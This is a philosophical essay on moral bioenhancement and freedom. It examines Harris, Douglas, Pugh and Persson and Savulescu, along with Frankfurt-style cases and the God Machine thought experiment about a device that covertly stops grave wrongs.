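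Cohen also considers making an unfree act free by adding an alternative. Suppose the man with the rugby ticket had no choice but to give it to his friend. We could make him free by adding the option of wasting the ticket, or of giving it to someone else who would enjoy it just as much. If either addition is better, Cohen thinks it is surely the second. Preferring the first seems like valuing risk for its own sake, and it suggests that the man's freedom would be more valuable still if he could do something far worse, such as burning down the stadium. Swinburne seems to accept this, but a good person has no reason to be sorry that there are atrocities she can't commit.

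A defender of Plantinga can reply that praise is what matters. People deserve praise for doing their duty because they could have failed to do it, but not for picking one friend over another. Philosophers who accept Harry Frankfurt's examples, in which someone seems responsible for an act he couldn't have avoided, will not be convinced. Cohen offers answers that don't depend on those examples.

First, Cohen argues that people who can't neglect their duty may still earn praise by doing more than it requires, a point Pruss also considered. Cohen admits that this isn't decisive. Plantinga could reply that perhaps everyone God might have created would always have settled for the lesser good, just as everyone might have suffered from transworld depravity. In that case, no innocent person would ever have earned this sort of praise.

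Cohen then uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between two kinds of responsibility. You can deserve credit for a good deed because it shows what you care about, or because you met a demand that others could have blamed you for failing to meet. Someone who helps one stranger when she could have helped another earns the first kind of credit, while someone who helps a stranger when she could have hurt him earns both. Cohen allows that having both may be better. But in each case the stranger gets the same help from someone who freely chose to give it, and Cohen sees no reason to think that one deed that earns both kinds of credit outweighs any number that earn only the first.

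### What innocent people could not achieve

The strongest reply to Cohen is that an innocent world lacks some of the acts people most admire. Suppose a man who can't pay his rent finds a wallet full of cash, badly wants to keep it, and takes it back to its owner. Nobody in an innocent world could do this. Nor could anyone there forgive a serious wrong, or refuse an order to commit one. Giving away rugby tickets seems to be a different kind of good from these acts, so doubling the number of tickets may not make up for losing them.

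A. A. Howsepian, whose argument Cowan reports, argues that people who can do wrong but never do it perform more good acts than people who can't do wrong. His reasons are that refraining from evil is itself a good act, and that nobody can refrain from something she knows to be impossible for her. Cowan replies that a person refrains from an evil act if she understands that it is evil and decides against it because she doesn't want to do evil, whether or not she was able to do it. He also objects that, on Howsepian's view, someone who has to fight strong desires to do evil is better than someone whose good character makes it easy to resist.

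Cowan's second objection is persuasive about character, but the man with the wallet still seems to have achieved something by resisting temptation. For Plantinga to be right, though, this achievement would need lexical priority over innocent freedom, meaning that even one instance of it would outweigh any amount of innocent freedom. Friendship and music are different kinds of good, but it does not follow that one friendship is worth more than all the music in the world. If resisting temptation had lexical priority, it would be better for one man to return one wallet than for a billion people to spend long lives freely choosing among good things, which hardly anyone would believe.

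Someone could reply instead that the two kinds of good cannot be compared. This would undermine Cohen's argument, which assumes that worlds can be ranked, but it would also undermine the claim that the world with wrongdoing is better.

The innocent world may also have more room for achievement than it first appears. Cohen imagines a world with no evil of any kind, but a world without moral evil could still have plagues. A doctor who could blamelessly have stayed at home might volunteer to work in an infected city, which would take great courage. The innocent world would still lack honesty in the face of temptation and forgiveness for serious wrongs. These are real losses, but people there need not be dull or passive.

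A world could lack the possibility of moral evil in two ways. People might make no free choices, or they might choose freely but never do wrong, either because they have no bad options or because they have no inclination to take them. A mother holding a kitchen knife, for example, is physically able to stab her child but may be incapable of wanting to. Compatibilists can call her free even if her love determines what she does, and libertarians can too if she is also free to choose among several good things, such as what to cook.

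Burgess's clockwork toy and Augustine's stone illustrate the first world and are little help in understanding the second. Hauskeller's third world, read literally, covers both. In the earlier example, where freedom was worth 10 points, the free world scored 6 with minor wrongs and −2 with grave ones. If innocent freedom is worth only 7 points, because it leaves out some kinds of achievement, the innocent world scores 7 and is still better than the free world with minor wrongs. If innocent freedom is worth 5, the innocent world is slightly worse than the free world with minor wrongs but still much better than the one with grave wrongs.

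## Which interventions remove moral freedom and which do not

Real candidates for moral enhancement have many wrong options, unlike the people in Cohen's innocent world, who never had any. How much of their freedom a treatment removes depends on where it intervenes.

Suppose Victor believes that his business partner has cheated him. He comes to hate the man, decides to murder him and stirs poison into his coffee, and the partner dies. An accountant could have shown Victor that no money was missing. A drug could have weakened his hatred. A brain implant could have made him unable to decide on murder, or let him decide and then frozen his hand over the cup. Or somebody could have swapped the poison for sugar.

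| What the intervention changes | Can Victor still decide to kill? | Can he still try? | Can his partner still die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His hatred | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| His choice | No | No | No |
| His act | Yes | No | No |
| The result | Yes | Yes | No |

Harris recommends improving people's reasoning, and hardly anyone objects to that. Once Victor sees from the accounts that he hasn't lost money, he no longer has his old reason to poison his partner, but he is still able to. Because better reasoning leaves people able to do wrong, it is also an unreliable protection against wrongdoing. Persson and Savulescu point out that it does little for people who already know what is right but are too weak-willed to do it. If Victor really had lost money, he might use better reasoning to plan the murder more carefully.

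### Choice and action

In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, Pugh distinguishes *freedom of choice*, the freedom to decide what to do, from *freedom of action*, the freedom to act on that decision. Freezing Victor's hand takes away only his freedom of action. Harris shifts between these two freedoms. He worries about measures that would make immoral acts impossible, but he also celebrates the joy of choosing, so his critics have read him in different ways. According to Pugh, Persson and Savulescu think he fears that enhanced people could not act immorally, while the philosopher David DeGrazia thinks he fears that they could not choose to.

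Pugh, following the bioethicist John McMillan, argues that Burgess's chaplain makes a factual error when he says that Alex can no longer make moral choices. Alex can still decide on violence, and the nausea only stops him from carrying it out. In Pugh's view, Alex would lose his freedom of choice under a revised technique that kept him from ever deciding on violence.

The novel doesn't fit this account neatly. Alex often feels sick before he has decided anything, while he is still picturing the blood or sometimes at a mere thought. The nausea also makes violence so unpleasant that he gives it up, which is more like a threat than a physical restraint. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has made a choice, but not a generous one. The chaplain was right that Alex's kindness at the demonstration was the same kind of choice.

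Pugh thinks the two freedoms are hard to separate. If Victor can't form the wish to kill, he can't kill, even though nothing would physically stop him. People also choose in light of what they believe they can do, so nobody decides to walk through a wall. Aristotle described rational choice as a deliberative desire for things in our power. Once Alex has learned that violence makes him retch, he may stop choosing it. Pugh thinks such beliefs normally inform a choice without making it unfree.

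Interfering with choice may seem obviously worse than interfering with action. According to Pugh, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz thinks that the freedom to carry out evil acts has little value, since we ought to stop a murder, but that a threat to freedom of choice would be a serious problem. Prisons fit this view, because they take away a great deal of freedom of action and most people accept them. Pugh argues that Harris can't hold this view, because Harris values choice only together with the power to act on it.

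Blocking a choice may not always be worse for the person than blocking only the act. A man whose hand froze whenever he lost his temper would still be free to choose violence, but he would spend his life failing to carry it out. He might much prefer never to want violence.

Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, argue that a person can lose the worst options without becoming less free. They imagine Jane spending a dollar in a shop that sells ninety-nine things. She has no rats, so she would be no freer if the shop also sold rat poison. But Victor, unlike Jane, wants the rat poison, and an intervention that blocks his choice removes the option he would have picked.

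Their other example is more convincing. A woman whose rival is making her life unbearable sees only two options, leaving the city or killing him. An enhancement that reduces her hatred and fear might make her incapable of killing him, but it might also let her notice that she could persuade him to stop or make amends. She would then lose one option and gain several that she is more likely to be glad of.

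### Weakening an impulse

Most proposals for moral enhancement involve changing emotions, as a drug against Victor's hatred would. In his 2008 paper, Douglas says that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to make her future motives, taken in sum, morally better than they would otherwise have been. By motives he means the mental or neural states that make people act unless an opposing motive gets in the way. The alteration can make one motive worse if the whole set is likely to improve, and it need not be biomedical. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi whose racism leads him to an anti-Semitic rally, where he is sickened by the other protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers. He leaves with much less hatred, and so with better motives.

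This test concerns motives rather than freedom. The Ludovico technique fails it, but another treatment could pass and still remove freedom, as Pugh's revised technique might. Douglas's later definition, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), is broader. It counts interventions likely to improve a person's motives *or behaviour* as moral enhancement, so it might include the original Ludovico technique. Persson and Savulescu, in *Enharrisment*, distinguish moral enhancement from interventions that promote moral behaviour but undermine freedom.

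Douglas suggests weakening what he calls *counter-moral emotions*, which are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. His example is a judge named James, who knows that feelings from his childhood in a racist environment still bias him. When a defendant is African-American, he is more inclined to steer jurors towards a guilty verdict or recommend a harsher sentence. Douglas thinks that taking a drug to reduce this bias would increase James's freedom to be moral by removing a brute constraint, and he finds it hard to see how it would make James less free to be immoral. James could still pass an unjust sentence if he decided to. By contrast, a treatment that gave someone a powerful desire to donate to charity might introduce a brute desire that restricts the person's true self.

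Specker and colleagues explain that the true self here means a person's internal characteristics, while the brute self is whatever is external to them. They also cite the philosopher Russell Blackford's warning against believing in a "spooky kind of autonomy all the way down". James did not choose his bias or the values that make him condemn it. But for Douglas's argument, it is enough that James rejects the bias when he thinks about it and wants to judge fairly.

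If a judge were proud of his prejudice, the drug might do defendants just as much good. But it would weaken a feeling he stood by, so it would be odd to tell him that it had set him free.

It matters less whether a treatment removes a feeling or adds one. Douglas also imagines a person who believes he ought to care more about the global poor, and so sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. His sympathy grows, but this is a feeling he wanted. A new desire to give to charity seems to threaten a person's freedom mainly if he didn't want it, or if it is so strong that he can't resist it when he needs the money for his children.

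Harris prefers education to drugs because he thinks racism comes from false beliefs rather than being a brute reaction like, perhaps, a fear of spiders. Against this, Douglas cites psychological research, as it stood in 2011, suggesting that implicit racial bias is uncorrelated with stereotyped beliefs and involves different brain systems. He adds that we can treat an emotion without treating its cause, just as painkillers reduce pain without treating its cause. For example, therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by exposing the patient to increasingly spider-like things, without correcting false beliefs about how poisonous spiders are.

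This is a good answer to the claim that only better beliefs could work. But if James did hold false beliefs about black defendants, a drug that removed only his aversion would leave those beliefs in place, and he might go on passing the same sentences.

Harris also objects that morality needs some strong aversions, drawing on Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*, and Douglas largely accepts this. Violent aggression is usually a bad response, but it may be the right one when somebody is attacking a stranger. Strong sympathy for victims may make a donor generous but a judge unfair. Emotions therefore need fine tuning to suit the person and the circumstances, but the available tools are imprecise.

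Douglas also recalls that the physiologist José Delgado, who once stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, hoped in 1969 that the technique would help create kinder and happier people. Within months, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots. Douglas concludes that the risks call for caution, as in the rest of medicine, but that Harris has not shown that attempts at enhancement would typically make people worse.

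Harris later changed the emphasis of his objection. In a 2014 article that Diéguez and Véliz quote, he complains that such interventions bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes. Diéguez and Véliz reply with an experiment by Sellaro and colleagues (2015), who applied a weak electric current to the medial prefrontal cortex of Dutch students. Among the 60 participants, stimulation reduced implicit bias in responses to Moroccan names. It seems to have given the students more control over reactions they may not have wanted, without giving them arguments or correcting their beliefs.

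The laboratory study of responses to names makes it plausible that an intervention can bypass reasoning while it works and leave a person better able to reason afterwards, much as a good night's sleep does. But a single study of this kind can't show how anyone would treat a Moroccan neighbour, and the researchers were unsure of the mechanism. Harris says he is sure that some forms of moral bioenhancement could leave room for freedom, but he objects to many of the forms that people have actually proposed.

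### The determinism dilemma

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement would not reduce freedom, whether or not human action is determined. If people can be free even when it is fully determined whether they will do what they take to be good, judicious enhancement would only make them do it more often, perhaps always, as a morally perfect person does now. If people are free only because this is not fully determined, enhancement could never be fully effective, because their freedom would limit it.

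The compatibilist half of the argument is right about some treatments. A kind woman may find it psychologically impossible to torture a cat, and few people would think her less free than someone who could. If a drug gave a cruel man the same concern for animals, and he acted on it for the same reasons, his inability to torture cats would not by itself make him unfree.

But compatibilists don't think that every determined act is free. Most would say that a man acting under hypnosis is not free, because of how his behaviour comes about. If a treatment gave people an irresistible compulsion to hand over their money, they could be unfree in the same way. So whether an intervention leaves people free depends a lot on what counts as "judicious".

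The argument is also about people doing what they *take to be* good. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews. Strengthening Himmler's resolve to do what he took to be good would have made him more dangerous. A treatment could have improved him only by changing his beliefs or giving him feelings strong enough to override them, and it is much less clear that this would have left his freedom unchanged.

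The libertarian half of the argument has a larger gap, because it assumes that a treatment can't affect freedom. If a free choice depends on undetermined events in the brain, an implant might make those events determined. It would then be fully effective because it had removed the freedom that could have made it fail. Persson and Savulescu can conclude only that enhancement can fail as long as people keep this kind of freedom.

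For libertarians, this means a trade-off between freedom and safety. Suppose a man has a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone who provokes him, and a drug reduces it to 1 per cent. His choice is still undetermined, so he may still be free. If the drug reduced the chance to zero, he would no longer be free in this sense to hit anyone, though some libertarians might say he still refrained freely if his own earlier choices had led him to take it. If a million men like him took the weaker drug and were each provoked once, they would still commit about 10,000 assaults, compared with 400,000 without it. But among people able to cause Ultimate Harm, the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu most, a 1 per cent chance would be far too high.

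### The same drug for different people

Danaher (2018) asks of several theories of free will, one at a time, whether enhancement conflicts with what the theory requires. This is a better approach than the dilemma, because neither compatibilists nor libertarians agree among themselves about what makes an act free. It also helps explain why one treatment can make some people freer and others less free.

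Some libertarians care most about *torn decisions*. In a torn decision, a person has reasons for two or more options, can't tell which reasons are strongest, and decides without resolving the conflict. These libertarians think such a decision is free if nothing settles its outcome in advance. A drug that increases sympathy might remove a torn decision for one person and create one for another. If a father is torn between hitting his son and walking away, the drug might end the conflict, so that he walks away without hesitating. Another father, who has always hit his son without a second thought, might now have a reason to stop and face a torn decision for the first time.

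On this theory, the drug takes something from the better father and gives something to the worse one. But it would be strange for the better father to regret the loss, and his son certainly wouldn't regret it.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a popular compatibilist theory on which people act freely when their acts come from their own capacity to respond to reasons. If a man in a rage would lash out even with a police officer standing next to him, he is barely responding to reasons, and a drug that calmed him would make him freer. The same drug might leave a timid man unable to defend his daughter from an attacker, however good his reasons for doing so.

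Alex's treatment does badly by this standard. He can't use force even in self-defence, when he has an excellent reason to, because attacking and defending both make him nauseous. A treatment that stopped only unjustified violence would leave him much freer, but it would have to respond to whether the violence was justified.

Harris's later view is close to this theory. He describes the freedom to fall as the freedom to decide, for reasons, whether to fall, and he wants people to be able to keep testing the values they acquire. If that is what matters, he has no general objection to a drug that calms an enraged man enough to think. He would still object if the drug fixed the man's attitudes so firmly that no later argument or experience could change them.

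Harry Frankfurt's theory concerns *higher-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. A drug addict may crave a drug but wish that the craving did not move her to act. If she takes the drug against that wish, she is not acting freely on Frankfurt's view. James similarly does not want to act on his bias, so weakening it would make him freer. But the proud judge wants his prejudice to guide him. If a treatment made him act on a new sympathy that he despised, he would become more like the addict.

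The treatment might also change the proud judge's higher-order desires, so that he welcomes his new sympathy. His desires would then agree with one another again, and he would be free according to Frankfurt's theory. Many people will feel that this theory grants freedom too easily, which is why some compatibilists also consider how a person acquired his desires.

Persson and Savulescu argue that hormonal castration doesn't reduce the freedom of men who are sexually attracted to children, because it weakens a desire to do something they are not legally free to do. But people can still be able to do what the law forbids, and Harris wanted to protect that ability. Frankfurt's theory offers a better reason to think the treatment can leave a man freer, though only if he wishes he didn't have the desire. If he is content with the desire, the treatment may reduce his freedom and would have to be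 justified by the need to protect children.

### Leaving the choice and protecting the victim

The bioethicist Sarah Chan suggested leaving wrongdoers unchanged and free to choose, while a kind of safety net protects their victims from the results. For example, if somebody swaps Victor's poison for sugar, Victor still decides to kill his partner and does everything he thinks is necessary, but the partner drinks coffee with sugar in it and is unharmed.

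In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), Harris answers that agents are essentially actors. If decisions can't lead to action, he says, they are "both morally and practically barren". Pugh interprets him as thinking that people are morally responsible only if their choices can make a real difference to the world outside them. If the partner will live whether Victor decides to poison him or to spare him, Victor can't take any credit for the partner's survival.

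Harris is right about that one outcome, but the decision still has other outcomes. If a gunman shoots a police officer whose bulletproof vest prevents any injury, nobody thinks the vest has made the gunman's decision morally barren, and a court can convict him of attempted murder. Victor could likewise lose his partner's trust and go to prison. He would also remain free to do his partner good, since a net that catches only serious harm doesn't stop anyone from apologising or repaying a debt.

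Pugh also mentions the possible reply that responsibility may require control only over whether the agent himself is the author of the act. Victor would then only need to be able to decide whether to be the person who spared his partner or the person who tried to kill him.

The safety net might still affect people's choices if they knew about it. Victor can try to poison his partner only because he believes the powder is poison. If everyone knew that no poison, bullet or knife could kill, nobody could seriously decide to murder anyone by these means, just as nobody decides to walk through a wall. A secret net would leave people free to choose murder, but it would deceive them about what they were able to do. A net that sometimes failed, as bulletproof vests do, would avoid both problems, but some of the people it was meant to protect would die.

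## The God Machine and choices that could not have gone otherwise

Swapping Victor's poison for sugar protects his partner but leaves Victor as murderous as before. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, which is partly a reply to Harris, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a device that would change his mind instead. They argue that people living under it could still freely choose to do right, though they would no longer be free to commit the worst wrongs.

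### How the machine works

The story takes place in 2050. Scientists have modified human neurons so that each one responds to light from outside and gives off a signal when it fires. A worldwide network passes the signals to a powerful computer, the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

The machine leaves people almost completely free. It intervenes only to prevent great harm, injustice or grossly immoral behaviour, and ignores small lies and minor cheating. Once somebody intends to commit murder and is certain to go through with it, the machine makes him change his mind. He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person, assumes the feeling is his own, and attributes it to a good moral education. People in the story disagree about whether the machine should also prevent adultery and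 cheating in exams. It ends up preventing only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons close.

When Persson and Savulescu described the machine again in 2016, they had it stop murder, torture and rape but not petty theft or tax evasion. This doesn't quite match the earlier rule, since people can go to prison for tax evasion, but both versions leave most everyday wrongdoing alone.

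The two versions also differ in timing, which matters more. In the 2012 version, the machine waits until someone has formed the intention. According to a note, people are still free to *choose* to fall but can't act on that choice. In the 2016 version, the machine may act when someone is about to decide or immediately afterward, and it may make them forget the idea. In Pugh's terms, a machine that waits takes away freedom of action, and one that acts early also takes away freedom of choice.

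Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, considers a case where the machine waits to intervene and the victim sees his attacker coming. Since everyone knows about the machine, the victim might feel no more fear than he would at a horror film. But he would presumably learn that the other man wants to murder him, which would change their relationship. Young suggests that stopping the plan earlier might have advantages.

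Savulescu and Persson don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They would count the drug in their example of John, an Oxford mathematician who buys claret for his friends but looks away from a woman begging outside his college. When he starts taking the drug, he gets better at imagining what it is like to be her, and he gives her an apple because he now notices her suffering. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that nobody would call a sedative gas moral enhancement just because it stopped a man in the middle of an assault.

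In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) complains that Persson and Savulescu have changed their position. In 2008, they wanted enhancement powerful enough to *ensure* that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, and a device that guarantees good conduct seems to meet that demand. Now they speak of improving motives but still defend the machine, which Harris calls contradictory. They reply in *Enharrisment* that these are separate matters. One can consistently want better motives and also think that a device that merely blocks crimes could be justified. But Harris is right about the 2008 demand, because better motives make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

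### The freaky mechanism

Harris says there is no virtue in doing what you must. This remark is based on the *principle of alternate possibilities*, according to which a person is responsible for an act only if he or she could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that the principle is false, because something can rule out every alternative to an act without helping to cause it.

Persson and Savulescu adapt his argument by imagining a "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain. Suppose Maria finds her aunt's will, which leaves everything to a cousin, and could easily burn it. She thinks about what her aunt wanted and decides to hand it to the lawyer. Unknown to her, the mechanism would have irresistibly made her decide to hand it over if she had been in the process of deciding to burn it, but it never activated.

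Maria couldn't have decided to burn the will, but she made her decision for the same reasons she would have had without the mechanism. Without it, nobody would doubt that she deserved praise. Persson and Savulescu think responsibility depends on what actually led to a decision, not on what would have happened if the person had started to decide differently. If so, Maria deserves just as much praise with the mechanism as without it, and the principle of alternate possibilities is false.

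Libertarians can ask what triggers the mechanism. If an earlier pattern in Maria's brain infallibly indicates what she will decide, that pattern may already have settled her decision, and a libertarian will say she was not free in the first place. If there is no such pattern, the mechanism has to wait until she begins to decide. She could then have begun to decide to burn the will, so she had an alternative, though a very small one.

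This is a serious objection to Frankfurt's argument, but it does less to support Harris. If Maria is responsible because she could have *begun* to decide wrongly, people living under the God Machine can be responsible for the same reason. In the 2012 version, they can even form a complete intention to murder before the machine acts. To show that they are not responsible, Harris would have to explain why only a bigger alternative, such as being able to carry out the murder, counts.

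### The locked room

Harris compares Maria's situation to being in a room that you don't know is locked. You might be happy to stay, but you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you aren't free to leave, but say you still stay freely. Since you don't know about the lock, it doesn't influence your decision, and you might think exactly the same thoughts if the door were open.

They add a version in which you don't know whether the door is locked. You could try the handle, but you freely choose not to, because you want to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on something you freely chose not to find out.

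The example comes from John Locke, who described a man who gladly stays in a locked room to talk to someone. Harris quotes an encyclopedia article on Locke, according to which the man stays voluntarily but "is not at liberty not to stay". He adds his own examples. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you lose your freedom to travel even if you never try to travel. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If someone swapped the pills for sugar, they would lose that option even if they never found out. And if the God Machine wiped out Harris's Italian while he slept, he would have lost something even if he died before having another chance to speak it.

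These examples show that people can lose a freedom without noticing or ever trying to use it. Harris thinks Persson and Savulescu have to deny this, but they say outright that someone with the freaky mechanism is not free to decide to act immorally. They claim only that when such a person does right, she does it freely. Similarly, a woman with a cancelled passport can freely spend the summer at home, even though the government has wronged her.

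So the two sides are mostly talking about different freedoms. Someone in a locked room is not free to leave, but whether they stay freely may depend only on why they stay. Harris's examples support the objection that the machine takes away an option, but they do not show that people who would never have used that option act unfreely.

His examples may also overstate the option's value. The passport's owner is proud of it and feels safer for having it, and the hoarded pills reassure someone who fears a painful death. Few people are comforted by knowing they could commit a murder. People may value being able to use force against an attacker, but the machine prevents only grossly immoral acts, so it should not take that ability away.

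### Does "ought" require the power to do otherwise?

Many philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. For example, nobody has a duty to save a drowning child on the other side of the world. Harris says that if Persson and Savulescu were right about the freaky mechanism, they would have refuted this principle.

They answer that the principle requires only that you can do what you ought to do. Maria ought to hand over the will, and she can. The principle doesn't require that she could also have burned it. They would contradict the principle only if they said that you ought to leave the locked room even though you can't, and they don't say that.

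Harris also gives a more formal argument:

1. "Ought implies can" is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events settle everything that happens.
2. Indeterminism implies the principle of alternate possibilities.
3. So anyone who denies the principle of alternate possibilities must also deny that "ought" implies "can".

Persson and Savulescu point out that this argument needs some repair. Determinism and indeterminism are the only two options, so the first premise means that "ought implies can" implies indeterminism. Together with the second premise, this means that "ought implies can" implies the principle of alternate possibilities, so if that principle is false, "ought implies can" is false too. The repaired argument is valid, but only an incompatibilist would accept its first premise, and Harris himself leans towards compatibilism.

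Some compatibilists take "can" to mean "would if she decided to". If this reading is correct, "ought implies can" is compatible with determinism, and the first premise is false. Harris admits in a footnote that his argument does not allow for such a reading.

The second premise is doubtful as well, though Persson and Savulescu concentrate on the first. Suppose that nothing determined Maria's decision in advance, but the mechanism was ready to step in if she began to go wrong. The world would then be indeterministic, but that alone wouldn't settle whether she needed a real alternative to be responsible.

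Harris's worry has more force when applied to blame. Suppose the mechanism would instead have forced Maria to burn the will, but she burns it on her own initiative, out of spite. On Frankfurt's view, she can be responsible for burning it. But if she couldn't have avoided burning it, "ought implies can" seems to entail that she had no duty to avoid it, and it is odd to blame someone for failing to do what she had no duty to do. Persson and Savulescu reject the principle of alternate possibilities altogether, so they have to deal with this case. But their defence of the God Machine doesn't depend on their answer, because the machine never forces anyone to do wrong. They need to show only that people can deserve credit for doing right when they couldn't have done a grave wrong instead.

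### Making a difference

In his reply to Persson and Savulescu, Harris says that a debate about credit misses his point: "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty" (quoted by Pugh). Yet in the same article, he says that he is talking about moral responsibility, and that the machine would threaten the responsibility even of people who never choose to do wrong. It is puzzling how responsibility could be at stake if praiseworthiness is not.

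Pugh's Aristotelian reading of Harris offers a solution. Aristotle thought that a virtuous character deserves praise, but that flourishing is too good for praise and deserves honour instead. On this reading, the machine does more harm by stopping people from exercising virtue than by depriving them of praise. They cannot exercise virtue at all because their choices no longer make the difference to the world that Harris thinks responsibility requires.

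Suppose Anna's business partner has stolen from her. She is furious, thinks it over and decides to see a lawyer. If she had decided to kill him, the machine would have changed her mind. Her partner was going to survive whatever she decided, so on this view she isn't responsible for his survival.

This seems to set too strict a condition for responsibility. If you dive into the sea and rescue a child, you deserve credit even if a lifeguard was about to dive in and would certainly have succeeded. Your choice determined who saved the child, even though she would have lived either way. Pugh's reply in the safety net case works here too. To be responsible, Anna may need control only over whether she restrains herself or the machine does it.

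Other critics would say she doesn't need even that much. Pugh cites Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between *regulative control*, which requires genuine alternatives, and *guidance control*, which requires only responsiveness to reasons, the central idea of their theory. A trainee surgeon who makes a clean incision has guided the scalpel herself, even if a senior colleague was ready to catch her hand. Likewise, Anna's own reasoning guided her to the lawyer.

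Harris could drop the word "responsibility" and say only that it is bad when people's choices cannot affect whether others live or die. Swinburne's argument about deep responsibility for other people lends this claim some support. But the machine determines very few outcomes. Anna's actions still affect whether her partner goes bankrupt, finds another job or ever hears a kind word from her again.

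### People the machine never touches

Anna keeps her reasons, her decision and the credit for it. She loses the ability to commit murder. She also loses much of her privacy, because the machine has to read her mind to determine whether to intervene. Persson and Savulescu reply to the worry about privacy that an omniscient God would also know everyone's thoughts, and believers never complain that God violates a right to privacy. They suggest that there may be no such right. Someone who has never believed in God has little reason to accept this. Sparrow adds that the machine has power over people even if it never uses it, as a kind master has over a slave. This is an objection to being in someone's power, and it can be true even if Anna's decision was entirely her own.

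Most of what Anna does has nothing to do with murder. When she lends a friend money, she could have kept it without the machine interfering. So even if the principle of alternate possibilities is true, her ordinary good deeds remain free. The principle casts doubt only on the freedom of acts of restraint, such as not killing her partner, where the alternative was a grave wrong that the machine prevents. In the earlier calculation about devices that block wicked acts, very little of the good people do would therefore stop being free.

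Some admirable acts would disappear, though. Nobody could refuse an order to shoot prisoners, because the machine would stop anyone from giving it. Nobody could forgive a murderer or a torturer either. This loss is similar to what Cohen's innocent people would lack, but smaller, because people under the machine can still lie, steal and betray one another, and can still resist the temptation to.

Harris says that the machine would also prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as petty theft, and that whatever anyone might learn from torturing a child does not justify it. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. After describing how two parents abused their little daughter, Ivan asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

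The 2012 story includes a group of "freedom lovers", who want to be completely free. They take extra classes in moral enhancement and advanced cognitive behavioural therapy to get rid of all their wicked desires and intentions, so that the machine never has reason to interfere with them. Savulescu and Persson say that these people keep their complete freedom.

This is strange if complete freedom includes the ability to do wrong, because the freedom lovers can't commit murder either. Young therefore says it is open to dispute whether anyone could be completely free while the machine is running. If complete freedom means only that the machine never changes your mind, then Anna has it too, without taking any classes. The classes give the freedom lovers some assurance that they will keep it.

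### People whose minds it changes

Now suppose the machine makes Victor put down the poison. His decision to spare his partner isn't his own in the way that Anna's is hers, and he deserves no credit for it. Savulescu and Persson accept this. They say such a device undermines autonomy by replacing a person's immoral intentions with their opposites and subjecting him to an alien will, but they defend it because they think the loss is worth accepting.

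Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't show that Victor acted freely. It applies only when the mechanism stays idle, and in his case the mechanism intervened. Nor can the argument show that the God Machine leaves everybody free, because it doesn't cover the people the machine was built to control.

But Victor doesn't lose all his freedom. The next month he might bring his sick partner soup out of ordinary friendliness. He could do this only because the machine had kept his partner alive, but that is part of his situation rather than his reason for acting. A man whom a stranger once pulled back from a cliff can freely do good for the rest of his life. But if the revulsion the machine produced lasted and shaped everything Victor later felt about his partner, some of his kindness might come from the machine too.

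If a thousand people each had a quarrel bad enough to make murder possible and the machine had to stop one of them, the other 999 would have restrained themselves for their own reasons. On Frankfurt's view, all 999 acts of restraint would be free, while on a strict version of the principle of alternate possibilities, none would be. On either view, all thousand people could still freely help their children with their homework.

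### Not knowing whether you would have been a killer

The people in the story know that the machine exists but not how often it intervenes, so Anna can't be sure she is one of the 999. She and Victor both remember being furious and then feeling that killing was out of the question. Young objects that people in this world seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for refraining from grave wrongs.

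This is partly a problem about evidence. If Anna restrained herself, she deserves the credit even if nobody can prove it, just as someone who gave money anonymously was generous even if no record of the gift survives. The uncertainty also may not be much worse than it is now. Many people have lived in peaceful places and never been strongly tempted to kill, and they don't know what they would have done in a civil war. Anna can also look at how she behaves where the machine doesn't interfere. If she is patient with people who annoy her and honest when she could get away with cheating, she has some reason to think her restraint was her own.

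But Young's objection goes beyond evidence. He says that refraining from a grave wrong normally deserves praise because the person knows she could have committed it. Unlike Maria, Anna knows that she couldn't have killed her partner, because she knows about the machine. Persson and Savulescu say that the lock doesn't affect your freedom in staying *because* you don't know about it, but everyone in their story knows about the God Machine.

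They can still reply that knowing about a lock doesn't make it your reason for staying. A woman who knows the door is locked may stay because she is enjoying the conversation, and would have stayed anyway. Likewise, Anna may spare her partner because she thinks killing is wrong, without thinking about the machine. It would be harder to defend someone who had wanted to kill him and gave up only because trying was pointless. That person would be like the shop assistant who gives the right change because the manager is watching.

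The uncertainty also harms people in ways unrelated to praise. Victor thinks he would never kill anyone, so he can't feel remorse for what he was about to do and has no reason to seek help for his hatred. His partner, unaware of the danger, keeps working with him. The machine could reduce this harm by telling people when it had acted, but then Victor would no longer believe that he had changed his own mind, and his partner might find out too.

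### Whose intention is it?

Young also questions whether the story makes sense on the usual philosophical account of how beliefs, desires, intentions and actions are related. An intention normally links a desire to an action. Victor wants his partner dead and believes that the poison will kill him, so he intends to stir it into the coffee. If the machine replaces only the intention, Victor will find himself putting the poison away while still wanting his partner dead and believing that the poison would have worked. Nothing in his mind would explain what he was doing, and it is hard to see how he could take this for an ordinary change of heart.

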